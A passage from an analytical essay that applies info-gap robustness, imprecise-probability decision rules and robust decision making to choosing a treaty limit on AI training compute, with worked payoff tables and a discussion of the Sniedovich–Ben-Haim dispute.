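| 1 | 26.6 | 0.6 | 26.4 to 27.6 |
| 2.5 | 26 | 1.5 | 25.5 to 28.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 3 | 24 to 30 |
| 7.5 | 24 | 4.5 | 22.5 to 31.5 |

At ρ = 5, the limit holds over exactly the range of onsets in the example, and the minimax-regret ceiling is 25.

In this version, the ceiling does depend on the best estimate. If the estimate falls from 27 to 26, every ceiling in the table also falls by one. Negotiators who expect algorithmic progress to lower the onset before the treaty takes effect would have to include that in their estimate, and any error in the estimate would shift the ceiling by the same amount.

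The size of the harm also affects the ceiling, but only to a limited extent. At a harm-to-benefit ratio of 2, being one order too high is as bad as being one order too low, and the ceiling is 27 whatever the limit. With ρ = 2.5, a ratio of 6 lowers the ceiling to 26, but no ratio can lower it past 25.75, because a lower ceiling would reach the limit too soon if the onset is higher than estimated. A delegation that thinks passing the onset means human extinction would therefore get a ceiling only a quarter of an order of magnitude below that of a delegation with a ratio of 6, with a robustness of 1.25 instead of 1.5.

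### Whether the analysis is only local

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, has written against it since 2006. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) points out that info-gap robustness is the same quantity as the "radius of stability", which engineers and mathematicians have used since about the 1960s to measure how far they can disturb a system from its normal state before it breaks down. He accepts the measure for small disturbances. Under deep uncertainty, however, the estimate may be a wild guess, and nothing in the theory makes the truth more likely to be near the guess than anywhere else. He illustrates the problem with a large black rectangle, representing everything that might be true, and a small yellow square around the estimate, where a decision works. The analysis does not examine the rest of the rectangle.

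Ben-Haim answers that info-gap analysis is not local, because an info-gap model is a family of ranges that usually grows without limit. He agrees that a different best guess will usually change the decision. But in his view the analyst does not assume the guess is right, since the calculation measures how wrong it can be.

The version with a required payoff gives Sniedovich less support than he might expect. In the example, a ceiling that works at one onset also works at every higher one, so the results beyond the edge of the square are predictable. The ceiling that works down to the lowest onset is the most robust around any estimate, which is why the estimate did not affect the answer.

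The analysis ignores how badly a ceiling fails. Take the earlier variation in which a state outside the treaty builds dangerous AI, and the members need a ceiling of at least 26 to defend themselves. Suppose this can happen only if danger begins below 25, because only then is the secret run cheap enough. With a required payoff of 1, a ceiling of 25 still has the highest robustness, at 2 compared with 1.17 for 26. But if the onset is 24.9, a ceiling of 25 gives the members −40, while a ceiling of 26 gives them about −4.6.

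The parties can avoid this result by lowering their requirement to the worst loss they could survive. With a required payoff of −10, the most robust ceiling is 26, which meets that requirement as long as the onset is at least 24. This is closer to Ben-Haim's advice to planners, in a 2019 chapter that Sniedovich quotes, to think about the worst consequence they can tolerate. But the method does not determine whether a delegation's requirement should be a target or the worst loss it could survive, and the two can lead to different ceilings.

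Sniedovich's criticism is correct when the limit is on regret. At ρ = 2.5, a ceiling is acceptable if the onset is anywhere from half an order of magnitude below it to two and a half orders above it, so every ceiling is acceptable over a span of three orders. A ceiling of 25 is acceptable for onsets from 24.5 to 27.5, and a ceiling of 27 for onsets from 26.5 to 29.5. The only advantage of 26 is that its span is centred on the estimate, so the choice depends on the least credible number in the analysis.

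The estimate stops affecting the choice only when the parties have a range they trust. If they agree that danger cannot begin below 24 or above 30, then at ρ = 5 a ceiling of 25 is the only one acceptable for every possible onset, so it is the most robust choice whatever the estimate. But parties who have agreed on a range can apply minimax regret to it directly.

The most robust ceiling also depends on how the analyst measures error. The philosopher Jan Sprenger, whom Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), warns that the choice of measure is likely to affect the outcome and that even the standard literature often doesn't discuss it. If the analyst measures error in FLOP instead of in powers of ten, the ranges extend much further down than up in orders of magnitude. For example, an error of 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP could mean an onset as low as 10^26, one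 order of magnitude below the estimate, or as high as 1.9 × 10^27, about a quarter of an order above it. With the same estimate of 27 and the same limit of ρ = 2.5, the most robust ceiling falls from 26 to about 24.8.

Users of the theory have run into these problems in practice. Hayes and colleagues reviewed its applications in ecology in 2013, and their concerns included sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis and arbitrary choices in the error model. Sniedovich also quotes this review.

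### Whether it is worst-case choice under another name

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap robustness is a form of the worst-case rule. His short proof treats the error e as something the chooser picks along with the ceiling. The chooser then looks for the pair with the largest e such that the requirement holds for every onset within e of the estimate. Because the requirement must hold for every onset in that range, it is a worst-case condition, and the whole problem is a worst-case problem with e as the payoff.

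His claim holds in the example. With a required payoff of 1, the ceiling is 25 and its robustness is 2, so it achieves that payoff for onsets from 25 to 29. The ordinary worst-case rule, applied to that range, also gives 25. A required payoff of 2 corresponds in the same way to the range from 26 to 28. With a regret limit ρ, the info-gap ceiling is the minimax-regret ceiling for onsets within 0.6ρ of the estimate.

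Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a worst-case choice by assuming the chooser believed in a suitable range. He denies that the two methods lead people to the same decisions, because someone who already has a range in mind cannot adjust it to make the worst case acceptable. His argument concerns a chooser who knows how wide the uncertainty is and finds that even the option with the best worst case might give less than the chooser needs.

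Suppose a delegation accepts that danger begins somewhere from 24 to 30 and needs a payoff of at least 1. The worst-case rule gives a ceiling of 24, which has a payoff of 0 and so is certain to fall short. A ceiling of 25 meets the need unless danger begins below 25. The delegation would be sensible to prefer 25, so the worst-case rule and info-gap robustness lead to different ceilings here, even with identical information about the onset.

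Sniedovich objects that such comparisons involve two different problems, because only one of them includes the requirement. A worst-case analyst could add the requirement, but that would not help this delegation much. No ceiling has a payoff of at least 1 for every onset from 24 to 30, so the analyst would have to shrink the range until some ceiling qualified, which is the info-gap calculation.

Sniedovich and Ben-Haim therefore agree on more of the mathematics than the tone of their dispute suggests. Sniedovich is right that info-gap theory belongs to the worst-case family and shares its pessimism within whatever range it ends up covering, but it also requires different information from the chooser, as Ben-Haim says. If treaty delegations use info-gap theory with a required payoff, they argue about what each of them needs instead of the lowest credible onset, and no evidence about AI can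 settle what they need.

### Robustness and the chance of success

A more robust decision is not necessarily more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim warned in 1994 that the size of the tolerable error "has no connotation of likelihood". He has since published what he calls proxy theorems, which show that, under particular conditions, any change in a decision that increases its robustness also increases the probability that it meets the requirement, even though that probability is unknown.

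With a required payoff of 1, a ceiling of 25 is at least as likely to meet the requirement as any other ceiling, whatever the odds on where danger begins. It succeeds if danger begins at 25 or later, while a ceiling of 26 succeeds only if danger begins at about 25.8 or later, and a ceiling of 27 only at about 26.7 or later. Negotiators who cannot agree on the odds can still use this result, provided that they all accept the requirement and do not much mind how a failure turns out.

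When the requirement is a regret limit, the more robust ceiling is not always more likely to meet it. At ρ = 2.5, a ceiling of 26 has a robustness of 1.5 and a ceiling of 25 has a robustness of only 0.5. But if every onset from 24 to 30 is equally likely, each ceiling has a 50 percent chance of staying within the limit, and if low onsets are more likely than high ones, 25 has the better chance. The more robust ceiling is certain to have the better chance only if the probability distribution of the onset has a single peak at the estimate and falls evenly on both sides.

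Some users of the theory have added an assumption of this sort. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Sniedovich also reviews the climate study by Hall and colleagues, and he quotes a 2009 paper by Hall and Harvey in which values become "increasingly unlikely" the further they are from the estimate. He objects that this is not part of Ben-Haim's theory, which is presented as needing no likelihoods. It would be a strong claim to make about the danger onset, because nobody has evidence that the odds peak at 27 or anywhere else. A delegation that had rejected a probability distribution would be accepting part of one by making this assumption.

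Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, raise the same worry about robust satisficing, the wider family of rules for choosing an option with acceptable results across many futures. They ask whether such rules seem plausible only because people tacitly assign probabilities to those futures. They also ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable result when they could take robustness into account and still aim for the best one.

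Settling for a required payoff makes most sense when missing it has a consequence of its own. A bridge either carries its load or collapses, and extra strength is worth little. Compute ceilings have no such threshold, at least on the benefit side. With a required payoff of 1, payoffs of 0.9 and −30 count equally as failures and a payoff of 3 counts no more than a payoff of 1, but few governments value a treaty's results that way.

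### Where the requirement comes from

The requirement has so much influence that a recommendation based on info-gap robustness is only as good as the reasons for that requirement. In Ben-Haim's examples, the requirement comes from outside the analysis, such as a break-even return required by a fund's rules, or a standard set by law or by stakeholders. He says that deciding how much robustness is enough is a value judgment, which the theory can inform but not replace.

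An AI treaty has no break-even return, but a delegation can still give a reason for its required payoff that others can check, instead of just stating that it requires a payoff of 1. It might say that its hospitals need new diagnostic models, that these take about 10^25 FLOP to train, and that its legislature will not ratify a treaty without them. Experts can dispute the compute estimate. Other delegations can ask whether an exception for medical models, which MIRI's draft would allow, would meet the need without raising the ceiling for everyone.

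The delegation should state its requirement before anyone calculates which ceiling that requirement implies. It should then show the whole trade-off, including how much robustness it would gain by asking for less. It should also compare each ceiling's robustness with the errors people already have reason to expect. If the estimate of 27 assumes today's algorithms, two years of threefold annual progress before the treaty takes effect would use up nearly all the robustness of a ceiling of 26. Tenfold annual progress would use up all the robustness of a ceiling of 25, and sixtyfold would use up more than even a ceiling of 24 has at a required payoff of 0. A delegation that calls its ceiling robust should say which of these rates it has in mind.

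A delegation can easily choose a required payoff that produces the ceiling it already wants. If it wants 25.7, it can announce that it needs a payoff of 1.7, and the calculation will return 25.7 with a robustness of 1.3. An oddly precise requirement with no stated reason is therefore a warning sign. So is a requirement that changes when somebody corrects the payoff table, if the recommended ceiling stays the same.

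The regret version gives a delegation two numbers to adjust, so it is harder to detect when the delegation has fitted them to a preferred ceiling. It can reach a ceiling of 25 from an estimate of 27 with a regret limit of 5 (robustness 3), an estimate of 26 with a limit of 2.5 (robustness 1.5), or an estimate of 25.4 with a limit of 1 (robustness 0.6). A chair could guard against this by taking the estimate from a technical panel and the limit from the delegations before either group sees the other's number. The chair could also ask each delegation to commit to the ceiling its limit would imply if the panel later raised or lowered the estimate by an order of magnitude.

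A negotiator can test a delegation's required payoff by asking whether it would prefer no treaty to one that falls short of that payoff. For example, requiring a payoff of 1 implies that a ceiling of 24 is unacceptable. If the delegation would still sign a treaty with that ceiling rather than have no treaty, its real requirement is lower than 1.

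## Choosing with a range of probabilities

Worst-case choice, minimax regret and info-gap robustness cannot use partial knowledge of the odds. For example, every expert at a negotiation might agree that the chance of danger beginning below 10^27 FLOP is at least one in four, but agree on nothing more exact. Imprecise probability can use such knowledge, because it replaces the single distribution of the expected-value method with a set of distributions, and treats a conclusion as firm if it holds under all of them.

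Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, uses two urns of black and white balls to explain why someone might use a range of probabilities. You know that half the balls in one urn are black, but you know nothing about the mix in the other. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whether the winning colour is black or white. No single probability can justify this, because black and white cannot both have less than an even chance in the unknown urn. Someone who gives the chance of black as a range from 30 to 70 percent can justify it, since a bet on either colour might have only a 30 percent chance of winning.

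The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley are the theory's best-known advocates. Levi calls the set of distributions a credal set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), another philosopher, James Joyce, pictures it as a committee whose members each hold exact odds and disagree. Levi also distinguishes a delegate who has exact odds in mind that nobody has drawn out from one who has no exact odds at all. The two look alike from outside, but more questioning helps only with the first.

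### From disagreement to a set

The simplest way to build a set of distributions is to keep every expert's distribution instead of averaging them. *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2013) does this with 20 published distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The estimates differ because researchers used different climate models and different ways of weighting them. Many of the models rely on related data, so the 20 distributions can't be pooled as independent measurements. Even so, they indicate that warming below 1°C is very unlikely, and most put much of their weight between 2 and 4.5°C. They disagree mainly about how likely much higher values are.

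Averaging experts' probabilities can also produce an opinion that none of them holds, by linking events they all consider independent. Suppose two experts think that an early danger onset and a late treaty are independent. One gives each event a chance of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their chances for both events happening are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, or 27.8 percent. But the averaged chance of each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 25 percent.

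The trouble is worse when delegations also differ about values. One delegation might put the chance of an onset below 27 at 75 percent and have a harm-to-benefit ratio of 2, while another puts the chance at 25 percent and has a ratio of 6. Under the assumptions of the example below, both think the best ceiling is 26. If a mediator averages their probabilities to 50 percent and their ratios to 4, the best ceiling becomes 25.5, which both delegations like less than 26. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general theorem that when members of a group differ in both probabilities and values, no compromise pair of probabilities and values, other than a member's own, always preserves the preferences they all share.

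### The example with uncertain odds

Let p be the chance that danger begins below 27, the midpoint of the range from 24 to 30. The example spreads p evenly from 24 to 27 and the remaining 1 − p evenly from 27 to 30. Each value of p gives one distribution, and the experts disagree about p.

Consider a ceiling d orders of magnitude above 24, with d no greater than 3. The chance that danger begins below it is p·d/3, and if it does, the ceiling exceeds the onset by d/2 on average. Each order of excess costs 6, so the expected harm is 6 × (p·d/3) × (d/2), which is p·d². The benefit is d. The expected payoff is therefore

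d − p·d²,

which is highest at d = 0.5/p. This works for any p of at least 1/6. Below that, the best ceiling is above 27, at 27 + (1 − 6p)/(2 − 2p).

At p = 0.5, every onset in the range is equally likely and the best ceiling is 25, as it was under equal odds. If the experts' values of p range from 0.25 to 0.75, the best ceiling falls from 26 to 24.67 as p rises.

| Ceiling x | Expected payoff, p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 |
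|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24.67 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 26 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 27 | 0.75 | −1.5 | −3.75 |
| 30 | −7.5 | −12 | −16.5 |

### What the main rules choose

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule now known as maxmin expected utility. It finds each option's lowest expected payoff across all the distributions in the set, then picks the option for which that figure is highest. In the example, a higher p lowers the expected payoff of every ceiling above 24, so the lowest figures are all in the column for p = 0.75. The rule picks 24.67, which has an expected payoff of at least 0.33 whichever expert is right. The ordinary worst-case rule picks 24 because it assumes the worst onset, not just the worst odds.

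Two other rules narrow the options but can leave more than one. E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, keeps an option if it is the best under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality, which Walley favoured, drops an option only if a single alternative beats it under every distribution. Here, both rules keep the ceilings from 24.67 to 26. Below 24.67, raising the ceiling a little helps at every p from 0.25 to 0.75, and above 26, lowering it a little helps at every p in that range. Each ceiling in between is best for some expert.

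E-admissibility and maximality do not always agree. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent. Bet 1 pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, bet 2 pays the reverse, and bet 3 pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. A safe option pays 2.35 either way. The safe option is never the best choice, since some bet has an expected payoff of at least 2.4 at every probability in the range. But no single bet beats it across the whole range, so E-admissibility rules it out while maximality allows it. Maxmin expected utility chooses it. Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility, because taking bet 2 with probability 20 percent and bet 3 with probability 80 percent has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

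Interval dominance is quicker to calculate but rules out fewer options. It drops an option only if that option's highest expected payoff is below another option's lowest. In the example, it keeps every option from about 24.4 to 27.5, including 27, even though 26 has a higher expected payoff at every p in the set. Troffaes treats it mainly as a fast first filter.

If the experts' range widens to p from 0.1 to 0.9, E-admissibility and maximality leave the ceilings from 24.56 to 27.22. The top of this band rises by more than an order of magnitude, while the bottom falls by only about a tenth of an order of magnitude. The ceiling chosen by maxmin expected utility moves with the bottom, so adding a more pessimistic expert hardly changes it. But under the worst-case rule, the ceiling moves one for one with the lowest onset.

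Even a very wide set of probabilities rules out some ceilings. A ceiling of 25 has an expected payoff of 1 − p, while a ceiling of 30, which is in effect no ceiling, has an expected payoff of −3 − 18p. The lower ceiling is better by at least 4 for every p from 0 to 1. This holds even for a delegation that is sure danger cannot begin below 27, because a ceiling of 30 would still exceed the onset by 1.5 orders of magnitude on average. A delegation could defend having no ceiling only by arguing that the onset is probably close to 30 or beyond it, or that the harm-to-benefit ratio is much lower than 6.

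The size and shape of the harm also affect how much the probability matters. At a ratio of 60, the band for p from 0.25 to 0.75 shrinks to between 24.07 and 24.2, so delegations whose probabilities differ threefold would want almost the same ceiling. At a ratio of 2, the band runs from 26 to 28. With the lump loss of 18, the expected payoff up to 27 is d(1 − 6p), and the best ceiling is 24 at every p from 0.25 to 0.75. If p can be as low as 0.1, ceilings up to 27 become candidates again.

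### How much the even spread decides

On a list of whole-number ceilings, the example leaves only 25 and 26. MIRI's ceiling of 24 drops out because 25 beats it by 1 − p. This follows from spreading the probability evenly between 24 and 27, which makes an onset very close to 24 unlikely, and not from anything an expert established. Even if p could take any value from 0 to 1, the best ceiling would still lie between 24.5 and 27.5. An analyst would be wrong to present that as a finding, because it follows from an assumption.

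Suppose the experts still accept that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75 but allow the probability to be distributed in any way within each half of the range. The lower half's probability could all be at 24, or all just below 27. E-admissibility then permits every ceiling from 24 to 27, and maxmin expected utility picks 24, as the worst-case rule does.

Every ceiling above 27 is still ruled out. With a single distribution, raising the ceiling is worthwhile until the chance that danger begins below it reaches one in six. So if the chance that danger begins below 27 is at least one in six, the best ceiling cannot be above 27, however the probability is spread. A delegation could accept this limit while distrusting nearly every other number in the analysis.

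### Choosing inside the band

A treaty needs one ceiling, but the band from 24.67 to 26 spans a factor of about 21 in permitted compute.

Levi's answer is to keep the options that are best under some distribution in the range, then pick among them by a further test that reflects the chooser's values. If that test is the payoff in the worst future, the parties get 24.67.

Another possibility is to weight each option's best and worst results. With Hurwicz's compromise, applied to raw payoffs, the chosen ceiling jumps between 24 and 30 as the weight changes. Hill describes a version that gives a weight α to an option's lowest expected payoff and 1 − α to its highest. In the example, this gives a ceiling of 24 + 1/(0.5 + α), which falls smoothly from 26 at α = 0 to 24.67 at α = 1. Each α gives the same ceiling as setting p to 0.25 + 0.5α, so choosing the weight amounts to choosing a single probability.

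The parties can also apply minimax regret to the experts instead of the onsets. An expert's regret is the expected payoff lost by choosing a given ceiling over the one that expert prefers, calculated with that expert's probabilities. A ceiling of 26 gives the most pessimistic expert a regret of 1.33, and a ceiling of 24.67 gives the most optimistic one a regret of 0.44. The largest regret is smallest at a ceiling of about 25.15, where both experts have a regret of 0.18. Mistakes towards the top of the band lose more expected payoff, which is a reason to settle in its lower half.

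The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that the chooser keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a discussion paper on the Reserve Bank of Australia's website, discusses this rule alongside Gilboa and Schmeidler's and notes that Bewley's rule gives no guidance when several alternatives all beat the status quo. Parties with no ceiling today are in that position, since every whole-number ceiling from 24 to 29 beats 30 at every p.

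Once a ceiling exists, the rule gives more specific guidance, which depends on where that ceiling is. With p from 0.25 to 0.75, parties that start at 27 should move to between 25 and 27. Parties that start at 24 should move up to no more than 25.33. Parties already at 25 or 26 should stay there. A delegation that wants a strict treaty therefore gains by getting a low provisional ceiling adopted early. The rule also treats an unchanged number as an unchanged policy, although algorithmic progress makes a fixed ceiling riskier each year. If new evidence moved the experts' range to 0.35–0.85, 25 would beat 26 at every p in that range, and parties at 26 should tighten the treaty.

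### The argument for sharp probabilities

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. He imagines someone who is offered two bets, one right after the other, and knows that both are coming. The same bets can be written as two clauses of a treaty. Clause A permits some larger runs, and gains 15 if danger begins at 27 or above and loses 10 if it begins below 27. Clause B funds costly defences, and gains 15 if danger begins below 27 and loses 10 otherwise.

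Adopting both clauses gains 5 whatever happens. When p can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the expected payoff of each clause alone ranges from −3.75 to 8.75. E-admissibility and maximality, applied to one clause at a time, therefore allow a delegation to reject A and then reject B, giving up a guaranteed gain of 5. A delegation with an exact value for p would never reject both, because it accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, and every value of p meets at least one of these conditions.

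Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The chooser could act on the midpoint of the range, but anyone who thinks the evidence is too weak for an exact probability should also think it too weak for exact betting odds. The chooser could narrow the range after each choice, but then rejecting clause A would make a delegation more confident that danger begins early, although it has learned nothing about AI. The chooser could also plan ahead or judge whole sequences of choices. Elga replies that after clause A is rejected, clause B has the same consequences as if A had never been offered, so someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to treat B differently.

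In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes part of the case, accepting a point by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich that maxmin expected utility escapes the argument. A delegation using that rule looks ahead. If it adopts A, it will also adopt B, because both together guarantee 5 and A alone might be worth −3.75. If it rejects A, it will also reject B and end with 0, so it adopts both.

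Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* objects that Elga's reasoning covers only E-admissibility, one of the more permissive rules, and evaluates the two bets separately. Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) argues that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. On their view, a rule that permits, but does not require, rejecting both bets is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a flaw in the decision rules would not show that a set of probabilities describes a person's beliefs badly.

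For a treaty, the practical reply to Elga's example is to vote on the clauses as a package. Adopting both clauses beats rejecting both under every probability distribution, so maximality rules out rejecting both. The example is a good reason not to settle related clauses one at a time, whether the decision rule is maximality or minimax regret.

### When evidence widens the range

Elga also mentions a difficulty with maxmin expected utility, which sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose the parties agree that p is exactly 0.5, and someone offers a safety test of unknown reliability. The test could be right as often as 90% of the time, or as little as 10% if the most dangerous models are the best at hiding what they can do. After either an alarming or a reassuring result, p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Theorists call this widening dilation.

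Before the test, the rule picks 25, with an expected payoff of 0.5. After either result, it picks 24.56, which has an expected payoff of only 0.40 under the original odds. A delegation that foresees this would give up as much as 0.1 in expected payoff to prevent the test. The sensible remedy is to find out how reliable a test is before using it to set a ceiling.

A test of known reliability can narrow the range of probabilities. If p starts between 0.1 and 0.9, an alarming result from a test that is right nine times in ten moves the range to 0.5–0.99 and the band of ceilings to 24.5–25. A reassuring result moves the band to 25–27.5. But a delegation that starts with every p from 0 to 1 can never learn from such a test, because its range stays the same after either result.

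### Eliciting a set

It is better for a chair to ask experts for a lower and an upper bound on each probability, with a reason for each bound, than for a best guess and a margin of error. The latter produces a set built around the guess. Troffaes describes how to turn lower and upper bounds into the set of all distributions that satisfy them. If nobody states any bounds, the set contains every distribution. If the bounds contradict each other, the set is empty. For example, an expert who gives at least a 60 percent chance to an onset below 27 and at least a 50 percent chance to a later one has to revise one of those bounds.

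The chair should not then ask how likely each distribution in the set is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that using such weights to make the decision reduces the set to a single distribution. For example, equal weights on every p from 0.25 to 0.75 give p = 0.5 and a ceiling of 25, as if there had been no disagreement about p.

The set of probabilities can also reflect caution. Hill explains that under maxmin expected utility, a person who dislikes uncertainty more behaves just like a person with a larger set. A range of 0.1 to 0.9 may therefore reflect weak evidence or a cautious expert, and it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone. In public decisions, experts usually supply the facts and political representatives the values. To keep those roles apart, a technical panel should give the widest bounds it can defend on the evidence and leave the choice of decision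 rule to the delegations.

Experts may also misreport their beliefs. The usual safeguard is a strictly proper scoring rule, which scores forecasters on what happens so that each expects to do best by reporting what they believe. Theorists have proved that no ordinary rule of this kind works when the forecast is a set of probability distributions. A forecaster with a range of beliefs expects a range of scores from each possible report and may be unable to rank the reports. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) addresses this by having the decision-maker tell the forecaster how the forecast will be used, for example by averaging the distributions or by taking the worst. A forecaster who knew the exact method could tailor the report to it, so the decision-maker announces only the probability of using each method.

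Experts' forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known, and nobody will observe the danger onset unless the treaty fails. A panel could still score its experts on related questions that can be answered sooner, such as how much compute a developer will need next year to match a particular model on a particular benchmark.

When the harm-to-benefit ratio is 6, the most useful bounds are those near one in six, because the best ceiling is the level at which the chance of an onset below it reaches one in six. If the panel agrees that the chance of an onset below 25 is at most 15 percent and the chance of one below 26 is at least 20 percent, the best ceiling lies between 25 and 26 under every distribution that satisfies those bounds. If the panel cannot rule out a 25 percent chance of an onset below 25, the range extends down to 24. At a ratio of 60, the panel would need bounds near one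 in sixty instead.

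## Stress-testing ceilings with robust decision making

The decision rules so far select one ceiling from a list. In robust decision making (RDM), that choice is provisional, and analysts often recommend a plan for moving the ceiling instead of a single number.

Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of arguments at RAND over computer war games. In April 1982, as a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. Lempert (2019) argues in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the sceptics asked the wrong question, because a model too crude to predict a war may still help a commander decide which ships to send. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method under its present name in a 2003 RAND study.

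### The steps

An RDM analysis starts with the parties agreeing on what goes into the model: the uncertainties nobody controls, the policies they could adopt, the relationships that turn a policy into a result, and the measures they will use to judge that result. For a compute ceiling, the uncertainties are the danger onset and the speed of algorithmic progress. The policies are the possible ceilings and any rules for changing them.

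Analysts then run each policy through every future. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis backward, because RDM analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it would fail. In the usual order, the parties agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it, so they get stuck if they cannot agree.

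The search for what those futures have in common is called scenario discovery. In 2007 RAND tested the long-range plan of a water agency in Southern California against 200 futures. The plan failed in about 120 of them, meaning it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. Of six uncertain factors, a combination of three explained the failures: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of it seeping into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than planners expected.

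The parties next weigh the trade-offs between policies and try to fix their weaknesses. A fix often adds a signpost (something to monitor) and a trigger (the reading that sets off a change the parties agreed in advance). The water agency could keep its plan but compare projected supply with demand every five years, and act if the gap grew too large. Adding this check alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included some extra early investment and had 25 failures.

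The cycle then repeats, with new futures as well as new policies. In an early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, RAND ran four policies through 1,611 futures, each defined by 30 uncertain inputs. A combination of taxes and subsidies did best over most of the range. The researchers had examined only six of the inputs closely, so they used an algorithm to search the other 24 for futures that would overturn their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

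### Twenty-one futures for a ceiling

A small version for the compute ceiling needs two uncertainties, which together make 21 futures. One is the onset on the day the treaty takes effect, which can be any whole value from 24 to 30. The other is how far algorithmic progress lowers that onset before the next treaty review, which can be 0, 1 or 2 orders of magnitude. If the review comes after two years, one order corresponds to roughly threefold progress a year and two orders to tenfold, so the grid leaves out the fastest published estimates.

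A ceiling passes if, at the review, it is no higher than the onset and no more than three orders of magnitude below it. A ceiling that fails by strictness has banned safe runs more than a thousand times larger than any it permits. A ceiling of 25 that never changes gives these results:

| Progress before the review | θ = 24 | θ = 25 | θ = 26 | θ = 27 | θ = 28 | θ = 29 | θ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
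| None | too high | pass | pass | pass | pass | too low | too low |
| 1 order | too high | too high | pass | pass | pass | pass | too low |
| 2 orders | too high | too high | too high | pass | pass | pass | pass |

This ceiling passes in 12 futures, crosses the onset in 6 and is too strict in 3. The next table gives the same counts for other ceilings, along with each one's largest regret at a harm-to-benefit ratio of 6, assuming the parties could have chosen any ceiling down to 22.

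| Unchanged ceiling | Passes | Crosses the onset | Too strict | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 23 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 24 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 25 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 26 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| 27 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 25 |

Ceilings of 24 and 25 tie for the most passes, but they fail in opposite ways. Counting passes gives equal weight to letting through a dangerous system and being too strict, while regret does not. Measured by regret, 25 is much worse than 24, and 23 is better than both, although it passes in one fewer future.

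The limit of three orders is also a judgment, and it affects the count. With a limit of two orders, ceilings of 24, 25 and 26 tie. With a limit of four, 24 wins, and with six, 23 wins. A delegation that wants a strict treaty could therefore get a stricter answer by arguing for a higher limit, without mentioning the danger onset.

### Where a ceiling of 25 fails

The pattern of failures is easy to see in a grid this small, but not when there are 30 uncertain inputs, so analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method to find it. The algorithm starts with a box around all the futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures inside. The final box gives a short description of the conditions where failures are concentrated, such as "low rainfall and high demand".

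Analysts judge each description by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that it captures, and its density, which is the share of futures inside it that are failures. These are three ways to describe when a ceiling of 25 crosses the onset:

| Description | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset starts at 24, 25 or 26 | 9 | 6 | 100% | 67% |
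| Onset starts at 24 or 25 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 83% |
| Onset starts at 24 or 25, and progress is at least 1 order | 4 | 4 | 67% | 100% |

The method's boxes can't describe these failures exactly, because the failures form a triangle. The ceiling fails when, and only when, the starting onset minus the progress is 24 or less. The boxes hide that a low onset and fast progress are interchangeable. For example, a ceiling of 25 fails whether danger starts at 24 with no progress or at 26 with two orders of magnitude of progress.

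The results table for 25 also shows that algorithmic progress causes half of the crossings. Without it, the ceiling would cross the onset only if danger began at 24. The parties can do little about where danger begins, but they can write a treaty that responds to algorithmic progress.

### Redesigning the ceiling

Suppose first that the ceiling must last unchanged until the review. The onset could then be anywhere from 22 to 30, and the minimax-regret formula gives a ceiling of 22 + 8/6, or 23.33, with a largest regret of 6.67. The parties give up a lot of compute on the first day to prepare for progress that may not happen.

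They could instead lower the ceiling on a fixed timetable. At the start, before any progress, the range is 24 to 30 and the best ceiling is 25. Halfway to the review, progress could have lowered the bottom of the range by up to one order of magnitude, so the range is 23 to 30 and the best ceiling is 24.17. By the review, the best ceiling is 23.33. The largest regret rises from 5 to 6.67 over this period, so it never exceeds that of the unchanged ceiling, and the timetable initially allows runs 46 times larger. Setting the timetable requires agreement on how fast progress could be, but no measurement of progress.

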